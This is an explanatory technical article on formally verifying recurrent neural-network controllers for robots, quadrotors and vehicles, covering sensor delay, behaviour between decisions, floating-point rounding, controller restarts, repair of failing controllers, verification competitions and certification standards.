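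In the second study, a lunar rover navigates in the dark. Its position estimate can drift by 0.1 metres per second and its heading by 0.02 radians per second until it switches on its headlights, which use a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover could safely drive without light from each state, and built a rule that switches the lights on only when necessary. Random simulation, with 10,000 runs from each starting state, missed many of the unsafe states that the worst-case computation found.

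Neither controller had a memory. RoVer-CoRe stores V on a grid, with 100 points per variable for the rover. At that resolution, adding a hidden state of 16 numbers would multiply the size of the grid by 10³². Set-based methods need no grid, but they can be much less precise. On a simplified version of the rover problem, the set-based tool NNV computed unsafe regions 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's, and the ratio grew with the length of the run.

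### Readings that are late

A late reading can do more harm than an inaccurate one. The wind controller with the output −2sₜ + sₜ₋₁ cancels the expected position exactly. With a perfect sensor, if the wind shifts once by 1 unit and then stays constant, the car moves 1 unit off the centre line and is back at the next step. If every reading arrives one step late, the car's positions after the same shift are 1, 2, 1, −3 and −7, so it leaves a road that reaches 3 units to each side. The network still meets its contract, since its output is correct for the readings it receives. The plant proof no longer applies, because it assumes that each reading describes the present.

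To include the delay, the verifier has to add the readings or commands in transit to the plant's state. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) deals with a $300 four-legged robot with a delay of 76 milliseconds, which is almost four steps at 50 decisions per second. If such a robot had eight motors, the model would need up to 32 more numbers for the commands in transit.

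The same paper compares several kinds of network, all trained under identical conditions that included a model of the delay. An LSTM learned to generate a walking rhythm by itself and worked on the robot with a single tuning parameter. A GRU failed, which the paper attributes to its lack of the LSTM's second memory vector. A memoryless network worked only with a hand-tuned correction that had at least six parameters. The LSTM ran open-loop, meaning without sensor feedback, so its commands did not depend on what happened to the robot. This would make the controller's side of a proof easier, but it also meant the LSTM could not react to a push.

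Delay can also distort what a recurrent controller infers about its machine. Eschmann and colleagues noticed slow vertical oscillations in some of their quadrotors, which received velocity measurements from an external motion-capture system. They reproduced the oscillations in simulation by delaying the measurements by 10 to 30 milliseconds, or one to three of the network's steps. According to them, the network estimates the aircraft's properties from how its velocity responds to earlier commands, so late measurements spoil the estimate. A correction based on a sum of accelerometer readings, in which older readings count for less, greatly reduced the problem. A verifier would have to include this sum too, because it carries information from one step to the next.

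Eschmann and colleagues concluded that errors in the aircraft's parameters mattered less than people often believe, and that a large part of the gap between simulation and reality came from delays in the firmware and the state estimation. The rate at which the firmware calls the network also matters. They trained the network to run at 100 steps per second, so firmware that calls it 400 times per second must advance the hidden state only on every fourth call. Otherwise, the hidden state will advance by 40 milliseconds' worth of steps in every 10 milliseconds of flight.

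### What happens between decisions

A digital controller holds each command until its next decision, while the plant keeps moving. A robot that travels at 10 metres per second and decides every 0.1 seconds covers a metre between decisions. A verifier that checks the robot's position only at those decisions can approve a path that hits a lamp post between them.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes two sets for every command. The first contains all states the plant can be in at the next decision, and the second, called the tube, contains all states it can pass through on the way. The analysis continues from the first set, but the tube must also avoid the unsafe region.

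The opposite simplification is to assume that the controller reacts continuously. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition of a friendly competition for tools that verify neural controllers. One of the four tools, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, although the benchmark controllers hold each command between decisions. Sasaki and colleagues note that this can change the verdict, most visibly for a pendulum and a rotating rigid body. Even if such a verdict is correct, it applies to a continuous-feedback version of the system rather than to the benchmark itself.

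### Rounding

Most of the proofs in the earlier sections treat a network's numbers as real numbers, but a chip rounds them. Suppose the tank network with the fading memory runs on a chip that stores its memory as a whole number from 0 to 127, with 127 standing for 1. At each wait, the chip multiplies the number by 0.99 and rounds to the nearest whole number. This lowers the number by one at each of the first 64 waits, after which it is below half of 127 and the gate allows a fill. The real-number network keeps the gate shut for 68 waits, and a proof of this would be correct, but the chip would still break the tank rule after 64.

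More precise numbers postpone such problems but do not always remove them. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again, because the format has no room for the last digit. A network that counts its steps by adding 1 to a memory entry therefore gets stuck at 16,777,216, which it reaches in less than two days at 100 steps per second.

Rounding has also invalidated robustness claims for trained networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) present a search method for a trained network that a complete verifier had declared robust around certain inputs. The method finds nearby inputs on which the claim is false. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier return wrong results.

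Many verifiers now account for the rounding in their own calculations, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proved that this is not enough. Such a verifier correctly bounds the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network's output also depends on the number format and on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can vary from run to run. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. An attacker can use such differences to build a hidden switch into a network, so that it behaves well in the verifier's arithmetic and badly on the device. All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested were vulnerable to such attacks.

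Without an attacker, the differences are usually tiny and matter only when a proof has almost no margin, but in a recurrent network they can build up. If rounding adds an error of at most ρ at every step and the loop multiplies existing errors by 0.86 each time, as in the earlier example with the unstable plant, the total error never exceeds about 7ρ. Without this shrinking, the total can grow with every step.

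The limit ρ must hold for every order of operations the hardware might use. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound when the order varies at random. Xie and Alanwar say that their guarantees for recurrent networks do not extend to a deployed 32-bit version.

Another option is to verify the rounded network itself. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) points out that engineers often quantise a network after training, converting its numbers to a format with fewer bits. Verification then has to examine the quantised network, even if someone has already verified the original. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits after the point, as an interesting alternative because their rounding errors have a known limit.

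Kresse and colleagues use controllers that are equivalent to a Boolean circuit. The controller first sorts each measurement into one of finitely many ranges, which divides the plant's states into boxes called policy cells. A circuit of small lookup tables then assigns one command to each cell. A typical table has six inputs and stores 64 bits. The verifier analyses the same function that the chip computes, so rounding causes no difference between the verified controller and the deployed one. Earlier experiments showed that such circuits can match ordinary neural controllers on difficult simulated tasks. These controllers have no memory. A recurrent version would have finitely many hidden states, so it would be a finite automaton, though possibly a very large one.

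### Restarts in the middle of a run

In one of their tests, Eschmann and colleagues accelerated a quadrotor to 4.5 metres per second under manual control and then activated the network in mid-air. Activation resets the hidden state, so the network had to adapt to the aircraft while keeping it from crashing, and it did. A proof that starts from a hovering aircraft with a hidden state of zero would not have guaranteed this recovery, because it does not cover a fast-moving aircraft with a hidden state of zero.

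An inductive invariant I covers restarts if, whenever it contains a pair (x, h), it also contains (x, h₀), where h₀ is the hidden state after a restart. For the tank network that holds its number without fading, the invariant consisted of (locked, 1) and (free, 0). With h₀ = 0, a restart in the locked state produces (locked, 0), which is not in the invariant, and the gate would allow a fill.

Changing h₀ to 1 solves the problem. A restart then leads to (locked, 1) or to (free, 1), and adding the second pair gives an invariant in which the gate never allows a forbidden fill. The drawback is one unnecessary drain if the tank was free. Many machines have no such safe default. A quadrotor, for instance, cannot stop and wait for its controller to recover its memory.

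Whether a controller can recover its memory after a restart depends on what it has stored. A quadrotor's motion reveals its properties within milliseconds, so its controller can recover them. The four-legged robot in *Look Forward to Walk Backward* (2026) has a camera only at the front. It walks forward over steps and gaps, then backward over them without seeing them, relying on its recurrent memory. If the controller restarts on the way back, the camera cannot restore the lost memory of the terrain. An engineer would have to save the hidden state where it survives a restart, or make the robot stop and look again.

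### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails, retraining the network can create new faults while removing the old one. It also means redoing the network half of a contract proof, though the plant half remains valid. Kresse and colleagues' procedure, ReachECO, instead uses the failed proof to find the policy cells that need to change, and changes the controller only there.

Blocking the last dangerous action is often too late. Take the following car from earlier, which decides every 0.1 seconds. It starts at a gap of 5 units that closes at 25 units per second, and its controller never brakes. With single states in place of boxes, ReachECO would proceed like this:

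1. The forward analysis finds a gap of 2.5 after one step and a collision at the end of the second.
2. The program looks for a better action at the gap of 2.5. Full braking avoids a collision in that step, so the program tries it there. The gap is then 0.5, closing at 15 units per second.
3. From here, every action leads to a collision. The program marks the state as lost and goes back to the gap of 2.5, where it now needs an action that is followed by another safe step. There is none, so this state is lost too.
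4. The program goes back to the gap of 5 and looks for three safe steps in a row. Braking provides them, so it patches the controller to brake at this point.

Two failures may require different actions in the same cell. The program therefore collects all requirements and searches for one controller that satisfies them together. A patch can also send the plant into states that the forward analysis has not covered, so the analysis resumes from the earliest step the patch affects.

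Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops and that every controller it certifies is safe, provided that the plant model includes everything the real plant can do. If the reachable set stops growing, the certificate covers runs of any length. The procedure may return "unknown". In simulation, it repaired unsafe controllers for following a car, docking a spacecraft and steering a car in two dimensions.

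For a recurrent controller, the cells would have to include the hidden state. The tank's sensor is silent both when filling is allowed and when an earlier signal has banned it. A patch that bans filling on every silent reading would satisfy the rule but make the tank useless, so the patch must also depend on the hidden state.

### Verified controllers and flying ones

None of the 12 benchmarks in the 2026 competition has a recurrent controller. Sasaki and colleagues define the category in terms of feed-forward networks, and the 2019 suite by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also contained only feed-forward networks. The 2026 networks are also small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers each. The organisers reused the 2025 benchmarks because several remain open, and the returning tools solved essentially the same cases as the year before.

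The table sets some verified controllers beside recurrent ones that run on real machines. The first three are recurrent controllers from the earlier sections.

| Machine | Memory | Decisions per second | Longest run covered | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, simulated | two layers of 32 units | 50 | 0.2 seconds | proof |
| Two carts, simulated | 8 units | 10 | 0.4 seconds | exact reachable sets |
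| Cart and pole, simulated | two layers of 16 units | 50 | unlimited | proof, with the doubts described earlier |
| Competition quadrotor, simulated | none | 10 | 5 seconds | proof |
| Ten real quadrotors | 16 numbers | 100 | several minutes | flight tests |
| Real four-legged robot with a front camera | fixed size | 50 | trails of almost 8 metres | terrain tests |

The recurrent quadrotor controller of Eschmann and colleagues has 2,084 weights, fewer than the one in the competition, which has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and about 9,300 weights if it reads all 12 state variables. But a proof covering five seconds of flight would have to account for 500 decisions by the recurrent network instead of 50, and its loop has 36 state variables: 12 for the aircraft's motion, 4 for the motor speeds, 4 for the previous commands and 16 for the hidden state. The solver-based methods for recurrent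 controllers slowed down sharply after about ten steps.

Even the quadrotor with a memoryless controller is difficult to verify. CORA verified it in 33 seconds, but JuliaReach succeeded only after its users narrowed the range of starting states by a factor of a hundred. Training can make a larger difference than the choice of tool. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller from standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on whole sets of states.

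The evidence for the real quadrotors is broad but comes entirely from tests. Eschmann and colleagues flew in wind of about 7 metres per second with stronger gusts, hung up to 1.2 kilograms of water bottles from one aircraft, replaced some propellers with different ones, and hit a hovering quadrotor hard enough to tilt it by more than 90 degrees. It lost height but recovered. Several of these conditions would be hard to describe to a verifier, let alone prove anything about. But the flights cannot rule out a rare sequence of events that leads to a crash.

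The network uses less than 10% of the computing power on even the smallest of these aircraft. That leaves enough for a simple runtime filter, if someone can work out which states the aircraft can still recover from.

### What certification asks for

A manufacturer who wants approval for such a controller needs more than a proof about the network. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied how formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) could support the approval of learned components. EASA published guidance on machine learning in March 2024 that covered supervised and unsupervised learning and left reinforcement learning to a later issue. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE were drafting a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, and planned to limit its first version to models that finish learning before they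 enter service. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 appeared in December 2024. Under it, manufacturers set safety requirements for AI components and argue, with evidence, that the components meet them. This field changes quickly, so an applicant has to check which issue is in force.

Recurrent controllers don't fit neatly into these categories. The quadrotor network learned by imitating 1,000 teachers, a form of supervised learning, but the teachers were trained by reinforcement learning. Its weights are fixed after training, so it counts as a model that has finished learning, but its hidden state keeps adapting to the aircraft in flight. Two copies with identical weights can therefore respond differently to the same reading, so evidence about such a controller has to cover its possible hidden states as well as its inputs.
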